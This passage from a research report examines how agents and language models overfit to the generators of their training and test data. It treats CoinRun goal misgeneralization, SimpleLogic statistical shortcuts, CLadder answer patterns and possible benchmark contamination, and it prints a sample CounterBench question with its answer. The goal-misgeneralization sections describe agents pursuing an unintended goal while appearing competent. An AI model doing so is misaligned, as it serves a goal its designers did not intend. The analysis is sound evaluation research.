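In Zelda, where the player finds a key and leaves through a door while avoiding enemies, the raw score was 4.51 out of a possible 6.87 on generated levels, but ranged from 0.88 to 3.74 out of a possible 8 or 10 on the human-designed levels. In a comparison limited to one human-designed level, agents that had trained on only the other four scored 1.91, while agents with the same amount of practice on endless generated levels of rising difficulty scored 0.96.

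The Boulderdash results are harder to interpret. The agents scored 8.32 on the hardest generated levels and between 5.08 and 10.28 on the human-designed ones. As a share of the maximum score, that is a large drop, because the human-designed levels offer many more points. But the agents beat random play by 4.6 points on the generated levels and by an average of 4.9 on the human-designed ones. They usually died early in both, so the points they never came close to reaching may not matter much. The table's Boulderdash figures are therefore weak evidence of generator overfitting.

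Solarfox, in which the player glides around an open field collecting gems and dodging fireballs, is the exception. The agent played as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones. However, the result for this training method comes from a single training run, while the other games had four.

### How the generators were built

Justesen and colleagues studied the human-designed levels before writing their generators, so these differences arose despite an effort to avoid them. The Solarfox generator places gems in one part of the field and copies the pattern to the rest. Its levels can contain green diamonds, blue diamonds or both, and this range includes the single colour used in each human-designed level. Because the field is open, a designer can vary little else.

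The Frogs generator puts the player in the lowest empty row and the goal in the top row, then fills each row between them with road, water or forest. One of the five human-designed levels has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces, but this explains only one of the agents' five failures. The agents also lost on the other four levels, which look much like some of the generated ones, and the researchers could not say exactly why. Recordings show the agents always heading for the goal and sometimes dying at rivers with few logs.

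The Boulderdash generator makes each cell wall or open space based on the cells around it, which produces irregular caves. The human-designed levels have a fixed amount of open space inside a thin border. The Zelda generator creates a maze and removes some of its walls at random.

The researchers generated 1,000 hard levels per game and plotted them with the human-designed levels on a two-dimensional map to see how far apart the two sets were. The map only partly matches the agents' scores. The human-designed Solarfox levels fell among the generated ones, but so did the Zelda levels, where the agents' performance dropped by more than half. All five human-designed Boulderdash levels lay far outside the generated ones. Such a map compares levels tile by tile, and two levels can share most of their tiles even if a single wall in one blocks the usual route.

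The human-designed levels might also be harder, which would lower scores without any overfitting. Justesen and colleagues judged their hardest generated levels to be comparable in difficulty, but by eye. In *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a test of language models built on the same game framework, the human-designed levels of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban need much longer plans than the generated ones, which is a reason for caution about that judgment. Difficulty alone can't easily explain the drop from 57% to exactly zero in Frogs, but the Zelda drop could well reflect both difficulty and overfitting.

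Training on a broader generator can help agents generalise much further. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) generates two-dimensional physics problems from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. In every level the agent must make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red, and the shapes can form a car, a walking robot or a pinball table. The agents trained on random levels for 5 billion steps, with a filter that favoured levels they solved about half the time. The test levels were designed by hand, came in three sizes and were not used in training. The agents solved most of the small levels and a fair number of the medium ones, but improved slowly and unevenly on the large ones.

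One hand-designed level requires a car to back away from its goal to gain speed for a jump. An agent trained only on this level for a billion steps never reached the goal. Another agent, trained on random levels without ever seeing this one, succeeded about 5% of the time and became reliable after a little extra training. Matthews and colleagues say that such cases were rare, occurring in 2 of 74 levels. All the hand-designed levels are within what the generator can produce, unlike the Frogs level with the river at the start. The experiment is good evidence that skill can transfer to levels that a generator would hardly ever produce, but it did not test levels that the generator rules out.

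### A coin that never moves

CoinRun has this kind of blind spot. The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that collects coins and an agent that runs to the right do the same thing on every level. The unlimited agent in the first table solved 98.3% of new levels, with a margin of error of about 0.25 points (normal approximation, 10,000 test episodes), but this result doesn't show which of the two rules the agent had learned.

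In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place that the player could reach. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new setting the agent keeps its skills but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one that training rewarded. In this report's terms, "go right" is a shortcut, and the agent has overfitted to the generator even though it looks competent throughout.

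The raw scores largely hide the fault, because a randomly placed coin often lies on the agent's route. In an independent rerun reported in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A program that only presses "right", "right and jump" or "right and down", without looking at the screen, collected it in 55.50%. The agent's 3.6-point advantage may come from dodging monsters. In one recording, the trained agent jumps up and down against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

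Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a different network and almost 100 million training levels. Their agents had the same fault. When the researchers made the coin invisible, the agents' rewards stayed nearly the same, which is strong evidence that the agents found moved coins by accident. The first experiment used only 100,000 levels, but training on almost a thousand times as many did not remove the fault, as one would expect if the coin was in the same place in every level.

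Every training level also ends in a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it. The training method also uses a critic, a second part of the network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given position. Its estimates were highest beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The agent had therefore learned two shortcuts that the generator allowed, each in a different part of its network.

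### Varying the coin's position

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000), agents ran past it far less often, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coin's position evenly over part of the level. Agents that trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

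A similar fix worked when the problem was the length of training episodes rather than the spatial layout of levels. In a small grid game, also by Shah and colleagues, the agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields to protect itself from monsters. Training episodes of 25 steps ended while monsters were still around, so always collecting shields worked well. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agents kept collecting shields after the last monster was gone and gathered fewer apples as a result. Training episodes of 100 steps included play after the monsters had disappeared, and agents trained on them played almost identically to agents trained on the full 200.

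Later work showed that the 2% variation that worked in CoinRun is not enough in every game. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games and varied the share of training levels that separate the right goal from the wrong one, from 0.001% to 10%. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. Agents still ran to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. A second game also needed about 10%, and a third only about 1%. Langosco and colleagues tested nothing between 0 and 2%, so their experiment does not show where the threshold lies in CoinRun.

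A short argument from the same paper explains why there should be a threshold at all.

1. Put every level's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and let a be the share of training levels that separate the two goals.
2. An agent that follows the wrong goal perfectly does as well as possible on all the other levels. On the separating levels it loses at most 1 each, so its average loss is at most a.
3. Real training stops somewhere short of the best possible average. Call the remaining shortfall e.
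4. If a is no larger than e, an agent with entirely the wrong goal can be an acceptable result of training.

In CoinRun, an agent that runs right still finds more than half of the moved coins. When 2% of levels have moved coins, an agent that ignores them loses roughly 0.02 × 0.4, or less than 1%, of the available reward. It is slightly surprising that so small a loss changed the agents' behaviour, and unsurprising that similar shares of altered levels failed to do so elsewhere. The wrong goal can therefore survive training, but whether it does depends on the network and the training algorithm.

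Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that replay the levels with the highest regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent got. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, levels with the cheese away from the corner have high regret, so the agent meets them more often. In the corner game, all these methods worked when only 1% of the levels were separating levels. They can fail when they have to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's own past play, which is why one of them did worse than plain random sampling in the game with keys and chests. If the generator always puts the cheese in the corner, there are no separating levels to replay unless the method can also edit levels to move the cheese.

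Armstrong and colleagues, two of them at the company Aligned AI, tried a remedy that does not change the training levels. Their proprietary method compared images from training with images from 50 levels with moved coins and produced two candidate goals. A person chose the correct one, and the agent then practised on moved-coin levels with this goal as its reward. It collected 71.70% of moved coins, 16 percentage points more than the program that only goes right. The method still requires levels from outside the original generator and a person who can recognize the intended goal.

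### Mazes with more than one clue

Langosco and colleagues built three more tests from Procgen games. In the first, they fixed the cheese in the upper right corner of the maze, and the agents later ran to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. Performance on fully random placement improved as the region grew, but the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. This fix therefore took more variation than in CoinRun, where the coin varied within the rightmost fifth of the level.

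In the second test, the agents trained on mazes with a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so they could not rely on position. They then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so colour influenced their choice more than shape did. The training levels did not make either choice more correct, so the result counts as a failure only if the experimenter meant "collect lines" rather than "collect yellow things".

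In a much larger experiment, shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of the earlier result. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, with a new maze in every episode. They then recorded which object each agent reached first for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. The choices were consistent enough that one score per object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. The two experiments used different objects and networks, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A tester who knows exactly what a generator leaves constant can therefore list the possible shortcuts but cannot reliably predict which one an agent will learn.

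In the third test by Langosco and colleagues, agents used keys to open chests, and only opening a chest brought a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The agents had opened chests for reward throughout training, but in levels where keys were scarce. A generator that gets a proportion wrong can therefore do the same damage as one that leaves out a feature.

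### Planted gaps and an unplanned one

These experiments identify the cause of the fault more clearly than most evidence on generators can. When two sets of agents differ only in whether 2% of their training levels had a moved coin, little else could explain the difference in their behavior. But the researchers knew about both gaps before they tested for them. Langosco and colleagues created the gap in the maze game by removing Procgen's random placement of the cheese. The gap in CoinRun already existed, in a generator that its designers had written to measure generalization. Results like these therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a generator has such a gap by accident, or how much harm it usually does.

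The four generators of Justesen and colleagues are better evidence on that point, since nobody planted anything in them. Shah and colleagues describe another unplanned case. A different team had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, in a three-dimensional world with generated obstacles. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and lost reward at one sphere after another. The agent observed its rewards, so it had the information to notice the mistake. Varying the obstacles and the order of the spheres had not helped, because the bot it followed in training was reliable.

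Agents also learn unintended shortcuts in games that are not procedurally generated. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that play the tennis game Pong by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and finds that agents often fail on simplified versions of games they have mastered.

The small size of the agents is a more serious limit on how far the results apply to current AI systems. Training one agent took Langosco and colleagues about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, starting from a network with no prior knowledge. Nothing in such a network favours the idea that a game is about its coins. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about games before it is trained to play one, which might steer it towards the intended rule, but how far skills from generated puzzles transfer in language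 models is a question for separate experiments.

Brown and Young found some evidence of how earlier training matters, using agents that are just as small. Of their 108 agents, 96 trained on one object and then another. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agents came to value it more and learned much less about the second object's new features. In those cases, swapping the order of the two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably, even though the generator supplied the same kinds of maze in both.

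## Training and ablation experiments with generated logic and causal questions

In CoinRun, agents learned a shortcut because the generator always put the coin in the same place. A generator that can produce every possible item can still teach a shortcut, because some features may occur more often with one answer than the other. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* using BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018.

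Each SimpleLogic problem lists facts and rules about a person, and the task is to decide whether a given statement follows from them. Suppose Alice is smart, and the rules are "if smart, then evil" and "if smart and cautious, then sad". It follows that Alice is evil, but not that she is sad. The adjectives have no meaning beyond the rules. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives, has up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and takes at most six steps of reasoning.

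A simple procedure called forward chaining solves every such problem. It keeps a list of known facts, applies each rule whose conditions are all on the list, adds the conclusions, and repeats until nothing new appears. Forward chaining is fast, so Yehuda and colleagues' theorem does not limit generators here. BERT is also large enough for the task. Zhang and colleagues set its parameters by hand so that most layers each carry out one round of forward chaining, and this version solved every problem of up to ten steps.

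### Two samplers for the same problems

SimpleLogic has no obviously neutral way to sample problems. If a program picks uniformly from all possible problems, over 99.99% of its output has 30 adjectives and 120 rules, because large problems vastly outnumber small ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two samplers that produce problems of all sizes.

Rule-Priority draws the numbers of adjectives, rules and facts, generates the rules and facts at random, and picks an adjective to ask about. It then computes the answer by forward chaining.

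Label-Priority chooses the answers first, arranging the adjectives in layers and marking each one true or false at random. Every adjective above the bottom layer then gets a rule whose conditions come from the layer below and have the same mark as that adjective. The program then adds random rules, leaving out any that would make a false adjective true, and states the bottom layer's true adjectives as facts.

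Each sampler can produce every problem in SimpleLogic. The researchers drew 560,000 problems per sampler, 80,000 at each depth (number of reasoning steps) from 0 to 6, and set some aside for testing. LP* in the table is a slightly altered Label-Priority sampler that tends to allow more alternative proofs of the same conclusion.

| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
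|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | LP* | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

At depth 6, the network trained on Rule-Priority problems scored 38 points lower on Label-Priority problems. BERT can learn to solve those problems, since the network trained on Label-Priority solved 99.0% of them. That network's own drop was largest at depth 2, from 99.9% to 53.0%, on Rule-Priority problems that the other network solved almost perfectly. Because each sampler's problems were solved by a network trained on them, greater difficulty cannot explain these drops, whereas it could explain part of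 a drop on human-designed game levels.

A model trained on both samplers together scored nearly perfectly on both, but its accuracy on LP* still fell to 55.2% at depth 6. The LP* result is slightly weaker evidence because the researchers don't report results for a network trained on LP*, which would show how hard its problems are for BERT.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a SimpleLogic problem can make new conclusions provable but never makes an old one unprovable, so the answer is yes more often in problems with many rules. The answer is yes for 49.9% of Rule-Priority problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80, so a system can beat guessing just by counting rules.

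Zhang and colleagues call any such property a statistical feature. This one would appear in almost any sample not deliberately built to avoid it, so it doesn't come from a careless choice by the author. They found the same upward trend in Label-Priority problems and in evenly drawn ones, but its strength differed. A network that has fitted the trend in one sample will therefore misjudge problems from another.

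To test whether BERT used the number of rules, the researchers balanced the Rule-Priority problems so that "yes" and "no" answers were equally common at each rule count. If a share p of the problems at some rule count have the answer "yes", and p is above one half, balancing keeps all the "no" problems and an equal number of "yes" problems, so a share 2(1 − p) remains. At 80 rules, that leaves 339 of 2,322 problems. To balance all rule counts up to 80 and keep the dataset at its original size, the researchers had to generate ten times as many problems, or 5.6 million. Going up to 110 rules would have taken about 56 million.

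At depth 6, the network trained on ordinary Rule-Priority problems scored 95.5% on ordinary problems but 88.3% on balanced ones. Some of that 7.2-point drop may be because balanced problems are harder, since even the network trained on them scored 2.6 points lower on them than on ordinary ones. The rest is good evidence that BERT had been using the rule count. Removing this one feature through balanced training also raised accuracy on six-step Label-Priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, which is still far below 99.0%.

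Other features remain, and combinations of them are harder to remove. Among Rule-Priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer yes. The share rises to 97.5% if the rules also have a certain average length, and to 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 rules. Balancing the answers in these three groups would require generating at least 5.5, 20 and 55.6 times as many problems, respectively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is infeasible to remove all such features by discarding problems.

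They also conclude that learning to reason from data is difficult in general, which goes further than the experiment supports. BERT was trained only on questions and final answers, and had to answer in one pass without writing out intermediate steps. Current language models can write out the steps of forward chaining. The lasting result is that full coverage and 95% accuracy on fresh test items did not show that the network had learned to reason.

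### How CLadder makes a causal question

Researchers have raised the same doubt about far more capable models tested with CLadder, which generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Zhijing Jin and colleagues released it in 2023 and named it after computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level ladder of causation. The lowest level covers what we observe, the middle level what would happen if someone intervened, and the top level what would have happened if things had been different.

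According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a CLadder item starts from a causal graph and a question about it. The graph shows which variables affect which others. A program called a causal engine computes the answer, and a template turns everything into an English story. A typical item contains a description of the graph in words, some probabilities and a question, such as whether a treatment will increase the chance of recovery.

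*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examines what a high CLadder score shows. It reports that the original CLadder paper had over 380 citations and more than 20 other evaluations had used CLadder data. Jin and colleagues had been cautious, writing that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality". As an example of a stronger claim, Clarke and colleagues cite *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025), which reports that training on 100 samples enabled small models to outperform larger ones on unfamiliar cases.

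To avoid testing models on published items, Clarke and colleagues reran CLadder's code and produced 9,866 distinct questions. They wanted 1,200 of each of the ten types, but the generator could produce only 960 deterministic counterfactuals, 432 questions on collider bias and 74 on backdoor adjustment, so new samples of backdoor questions will soon repeat earlier ones.

### The shortcuts in the generator

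Many questions about average treatment effects give two probabilities of an outcome, one without the treatment and one with it, and ask whether the treatment will increase the chance of that outcome. A system can answer them without using the causal graph by comparing the two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". Clarke and colleagues plotted the first two probabilities in these questions against each other and found that they separated the "yes" answers from the "no" answers almost perfectly. The same rule worked for questions about the effect of treatment on the people who received it, even though some questions listed seven probabilities.

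Collider questions have a simpler pattern. A collider is a variable with two separate causes, as when either rain or a sprinkler can make a lawn wet. Each question gives a correlation between the two causes and asks whether one affects the other, but the program never uses the correlation to determine the answer. The answer is always no, unless the question asks whether one cause does not affect the other, in which case it is always yes. These answers are correct, but a system can get them all right by checking for the word "not".

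In the part of CLadder labelled easy, the effects have a consistent direction across all 37 stories with real words, so recognizing the story is often enough to predict the answer. The hard part systematically reverses these directions.

To test how well surface patterns predict the answer, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. They gave it the first, second and last probabilities in the question, comparisons between them, the question's length, and which words and phrases from a list appeared in it, but not the causal graph. It correctly answered 87% of the questions held out from training.

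The table compares it with two OpenAI models that reason before answering.

| Question type | What it asks | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | How likely is an outcome overall? | 93.8% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Correlation | Does observing one thing make another likelier? | 90.4% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| Explaining away | Does learning of one cause make another less likely? | 92.2% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
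| Average treatment effect | Would an action change the chance of an outcome? | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Effect on the treated | Would treated people have fared differently without treatment? | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Natural direct effect | How does a cause act, leaving out the intermediate step? | 81.2% | 86.8% | 89.6% |
| Natural indirect effect | How does a cause act through the intermediate step? | 81.5% | 89.6% | 93.3% |
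| Backdoor adjustment | Should one compare groups case by case or overall? | 62.2% | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Collider bias | Does one cause of an event affect another? | 100.0% | 58.6% | 94.5% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | What would have happened under fixed rules? | 48.6% | 88.9% | 94.0% |

An earlier search for shortcuts had missed most of this. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether simple features could predict the answers of 19 benchmarks, including CLadder. According to Clarke and colleagues, CLadder was among the benchmarks least open to shortcuts in that test. The features were counts of single words and word pairs, along with measures of readability, and none of them compared the sizes of two numbers.

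The type of classifier mattered too. Pacchiardi and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds up the evidence from separate features. In a treatment question, a larger second number means the answer is yes if the question says "increase" and no if it says "decrease". If both wordings are equally common, neither the comparison nor the wording predicts the answer alone, and adding them up doesn't help. A decision tree can use the combination by checking the wording first and then the numbers. A low score in a search for shortcuts therefore only rules out shortcuts that the classifier can represent.

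### Teaching small models the patterns

Clarke and colleagues then trained four open language models on CLadder's published questions and tested them on the new ones. They chose models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters that had probably not seen CLadder before. The models scored between 52.1% and 63.9% before training. All four exceeded 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000.

The researchers take the similar pace of improvement in such different models as a sign of superficial learning. This is plausible because the training rewarded only the final yes or no, so a model could succeed with any rule that produced the right word. But it is not conclusive, because the valid calculations might also be easy for all four models to learn. For question types with few possible items, some of the gain may also be sample overfitting, since the published training data may contain many of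 the test questions.

Before training, the four models already scored between 79.5% and 97.3% on questions about average treatment effects. Language models can apparently compare the two probabilities without having learned to do so from CLadder.

### When comparing two probabilities is correct

Directly comparing people who took a medicine with people who did not is often the right approach. It misleads only if the groups differ in some other way that affects recovery. Suppose the medicine raises the chance of recovery from 80% to 90% in young people and from 30% to 40% in old people. If 80% of those who take it are old, but only 20% of those who don't are, then 50% of the takers recover and 70% of the others do. The medicine helps both young and old people, but the direct comparison suggests that it does harm. Age is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of taking the medicine and of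 recovery.

Without a confounder, the direct comparison gives the causal effect. We can check whether this holds by deleting the arrows that leave the treatment in the causal graph and seeing whether anything still connects treatment and outcome. If nothing does, the outcome has the same distribution whether we observe the treatment or impose it.

In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew graphs and questions at random with their own generator, UniCo. Subtracting two observed probabilities gave the correct answer to 73.5% of the questions about average treatment effects. They did not measure this rate in CLadder, but the result suggests that a generator will mostly produce easy cases of this kind unless its author prevents it.

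The shortcut Clarke and colleagues found is therefore partly a correct method. Their plot shows that CLadder must have few questions where the first two numbers point to the wrong answer, so a system that always compares them will score nearly the same as one that checks for confounders first. The plot is strong evidence that this part of CLadder cannot distinguish the two, but it cannot show which kind of system GPT-5.5 is.

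Easy cases can make scores misleading in other tests too. UniCo's questions about treatment effects require a number rather than a yes or no. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 48.6% correctly when subtraction was enough and 17.8% when it was not, so its overall score on these questions would depend heavily on how often the generator produced each kind.

### Deleting parts of the question

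Clarke and colleagues also tested models on damaged questions. They first removed the background conditions and the description of the causal graph, separately and then together. Five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The researchers argue that formal causal reasoning needs this information, and that the models must therefore be answering in some other way.

The models may not need the causal graph on these questions. If nothing confounds the comparison, the two probabilities are enough to answer. A reader can also infer part of the graph from the variable names, because they already know that smoking affects the lungs and not the reverse. A careful person could therefore also lose few points without the graph. The small losses do show that the score is weak evidence of whether a model can use a causal graph.

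Next, Clarke and colleagues deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them, which made the answer impossible to calculate. The models' accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above chance, although the researchers had expected it to fall to 50%.

But a good guesser should beat 50% when one number is missing. Suppose a question compares two probabilities, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and only one is shown. If it is 80%, guessing that the missing one is lower will be right 80% of the time. Averaged over all values of the visible number, this strategy is right 75% of the time. CLadder's probabilities follow a different distribution and some questions use more than two, so the exact figure will differ. Still, a model could score 61% to 71% with one number missing without any knowledge of CLadder.

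When every probability is removed, a model has to rely on other clues. Common sense about the story may often be enough, and the answers to collider questions never depended on the probabilities. These clues are weaknesses of the test, but a model that uses them when the probabilities are missing may still reason correctly when they are given.

In a finer experiment, the researchers deleted one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from questions about marginal probabilities and ran GPT-5.2 100 times on each version. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but its accuracy fell to about zero when they removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question about other variables, it was right only 8% of the time, and removing any one of several unimportant tokens raised its accuracy to nearly 100%.

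Such swings are hard to reconcile with a reliable calculation. They probably come from GPT-5.2 answering without reasoning first, since the low baseline would be odd for the reasoning version, which got 99.1% of marginal questions right. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 got 74.9% of them right. These questions require multiplying and adding several probabilities, which is hard to do in one pass, so unstable guesses would be unsurprising.

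### Whether frontier models learned from CLadder

Clarke and colleagues think high-scoring models were most likely trained on CLadder data and learned its patterns. CLadder's published questions have spread to many public repositories, and newer models score higher than older ones. They also cite a report that OpenAI's o4-mini had produced text in CLadder's style without being asked for it.

This is an inference, since the companies do not publish their training data. Newer models are also better at most things, so their scores would rise with or without exposure. Sample overfitting, or memorizing particular questions, is an unlikely explanation because GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on the newly generated questions and between 94.1% and 95.2% on the four published sets. These results do not rule out generator overfitting.

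The results by question type fit the exposure theory poorly. The collider questions have the easiest pattern to learn, and the random forest scored 100% on them. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should do well on these questions, but GPT-5.2 scored 58.6% even with reasoning. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7% with reasoning, less than GPT-5.5. Some of the wrong answers may come from mistaking a correlation for an effect, which is the error the questions are meant to detect.

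The pattern is reversed for deterministic counterfactuals. Surface features did not help the random forest, which scored 48.6%, but the three reasoning models scored between 88.9% and 94.0%. The forest used only a small selection of features, so a large model could have found a subtler shortcut. But the features that gave the forest its overall score of 87% cannot explain the reasoning models' success on these questions.

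Two of the published sets also help show whether GPT-5.5 relies on familiar stories. In one, the causal relations contradict common sense, and GPT-5.5 scored 95.2% on it, the highest of the four. It also scored slightly higher on the hard set than on the easy one, although the effects in the hard set run in the opposite direction. So GPT-5.5 does not depend much on what usually happens in such stories when it has the full question.

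The forest scored 99.0% on questions about the effect of treatment on the treated, while all three reasoning models scored between 88.3% and 88.6%. One possible reason is that some of CLadder's official answers to these questions are disputable. A classifier trained on the generator's answers learns to reproduce them, including those that a careful reasoner would reject. Dai and colleagues checked 50 CLadder items of various types by hand and found problems in 8, such as missing conditions, ambiguous wording or wrong answers.

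### CounterBench as a second source of questions

If models had learned only CLadder's patterns, their scores should drop on similar questions from other sources. Clarke and colleagues tested for this drop using the 1,200 questions of *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which were generated with invented words so that knowledge of the world would not help. Half the answers are yes and half are no.

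In one example, Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. Plog happens when Druk is absent, and it leads to Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk is enough to cause Zimb, which leads to Yurd, which leads to Wrox. The question is whether Wrox would happen if neither Nuv nor Splee did. The answer is yes, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs and Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox follow. Two doctoral students who specialized in causal inference averaged 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions.

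Every commercial model that Clarke and colleagues tested on CounterBench scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 50.3%. CounterBench resembles only one of CLadder's ten question types, the deterministic counterfactuals, on which GPT-5.5 had scored 94.0%. Taken at face value, this 44-point drop is the strongest evidence of generator overfitting in the study.

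This result is hard to take at face value because the researchers asked the commercial models for a one-word answer, and scores on CounterBench depend heavily on the prompt. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4o, with no change to its training, scored 52.8% with a plain prompt, 75.8% with instructions to work through the causal graph step by step, and 89.4% with a longer procedure that included worked examples.

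Other measurements also disagree with the near-chance scores. Clarke and colleagues measured 50.4% on CounterBench for OLMo-3.1-32B, one of the open models they later trained. Dai and colleagues measured 68.3% for the same model and 67.6% for Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters. It would be strange if GPT-5.5 with reasoning were less capable than these models.

A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50% on a balanced test. Chen and colleagues observed this in several models, including GPT-4o mini, which answered all questions of four types identically. The same may have happened in the newer test, and counting the yes and no answers would help show whether it did.

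Even more surprisingly, the random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, well above every frontier model, though it had scored 48.6% on the same kind of question in CLadder. Clarke and colleagues suggest that it had learned patterns that carry over from one benchmark to the other, but they do not say which questions they trained it on for this test. If they trained it on CLadder, it is unclear why it did so well, since CounterBench questions rarely contain the probabilities its other shortcuts rely on.

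In either case, CounterBench probably has shortcuts of its own. In a plain chain of causes, removing the first one removes the outcome, so the answer is no. A yes requires something extra, such as an alternative cause or a cause that works by its absence. Words like "or" can therefore hint at the answer, and "or" was among the forest's features. A score of 79.1% from such features would mean that CounterBench is vulnerable to simple classifiers, not that the forest reasons better than GPT-5.5.

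CounterBench is also less independent of CLadder than a second generator should be. Its questions open with the same sentence as CLadder's, about a self-contained, hypothetical world, and are phrased similarly throughout. This similarity may be why training on 4,000 CLadder examples raised the four open models' CounterBench scores from about 50% to between 59.2% and 71.5%. These gains of 9 to 21 points are evidence against the claim that nothing learned from CLadder carries over, though the models may have transferred a habit of answering rather than a method of reasoning.

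### Training on CLadder or on a broader generator

Dai and colleagues provide cleaner evidence on transfer, because they trained the same models on different data and tested them on seven benchmarks. One training set, CDCR, consisted of adapted CLadder questions. Another came from UniCo, which covers 18 types of causal question and presents many of them in symbols, code and ordinary language. The right-hand column shows their average results on the six benchmarks other than CLadder.

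| Model | Training data | CLadder | Six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None added | 71.2% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | CDCR | 82.0% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | UniCo | 79.0% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 74.9% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | CDCR | 82.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | UniCo | 81.0% | 66.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | None added | 74.2% | 53.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | CDCR | 81.7% | 54.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | UniCo | 77.3% | 59.4% |

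Training the two Qwen models on adapted CLadder questions raised their CLadder scores by 8 to 11 points but lowered their average scores on other benchmarks by 5 to 7 points. This controlled comparison shows overfitting to the generator. Olmo is an exception, mainly because its CounterBench score rose from 58.2% to 77.1%.

Training on UniCo's questions raised the CLadder scores of all three models by 3 to 8 points, and their averages elsewhere by 5 to 10. So training on generated causal questions can improve performance on questions from other sources. The UniCo and CDCR training sets differ in size as well as variety. CDCR is smaller, and the researchers compensated with more passes through the same examples, which could itself have caused some overfitting.

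A further experiment kept the number of examples at 5,000 and changed only their variety. Qwen3-4B models trained on a single form of question, such as code, gained an average of 20.4 points on that form but only 7.6 on the other two. Training on a mixture of forms and causal levels raised scores by an average of 23.7 points, more than the 19.2 points that specialized models gained on average on the kind of question they were trained on.

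Shortcuts in the training data reduced accuracy much less than a lack of variety did. Dai and colleagues had rejected many questions that a simpler calculation could answer, which cut the share of such questions from 57.9% to 37.9%. When they trained on a set of the same size without this filter, accuracy on their test fell by 1.7 points.

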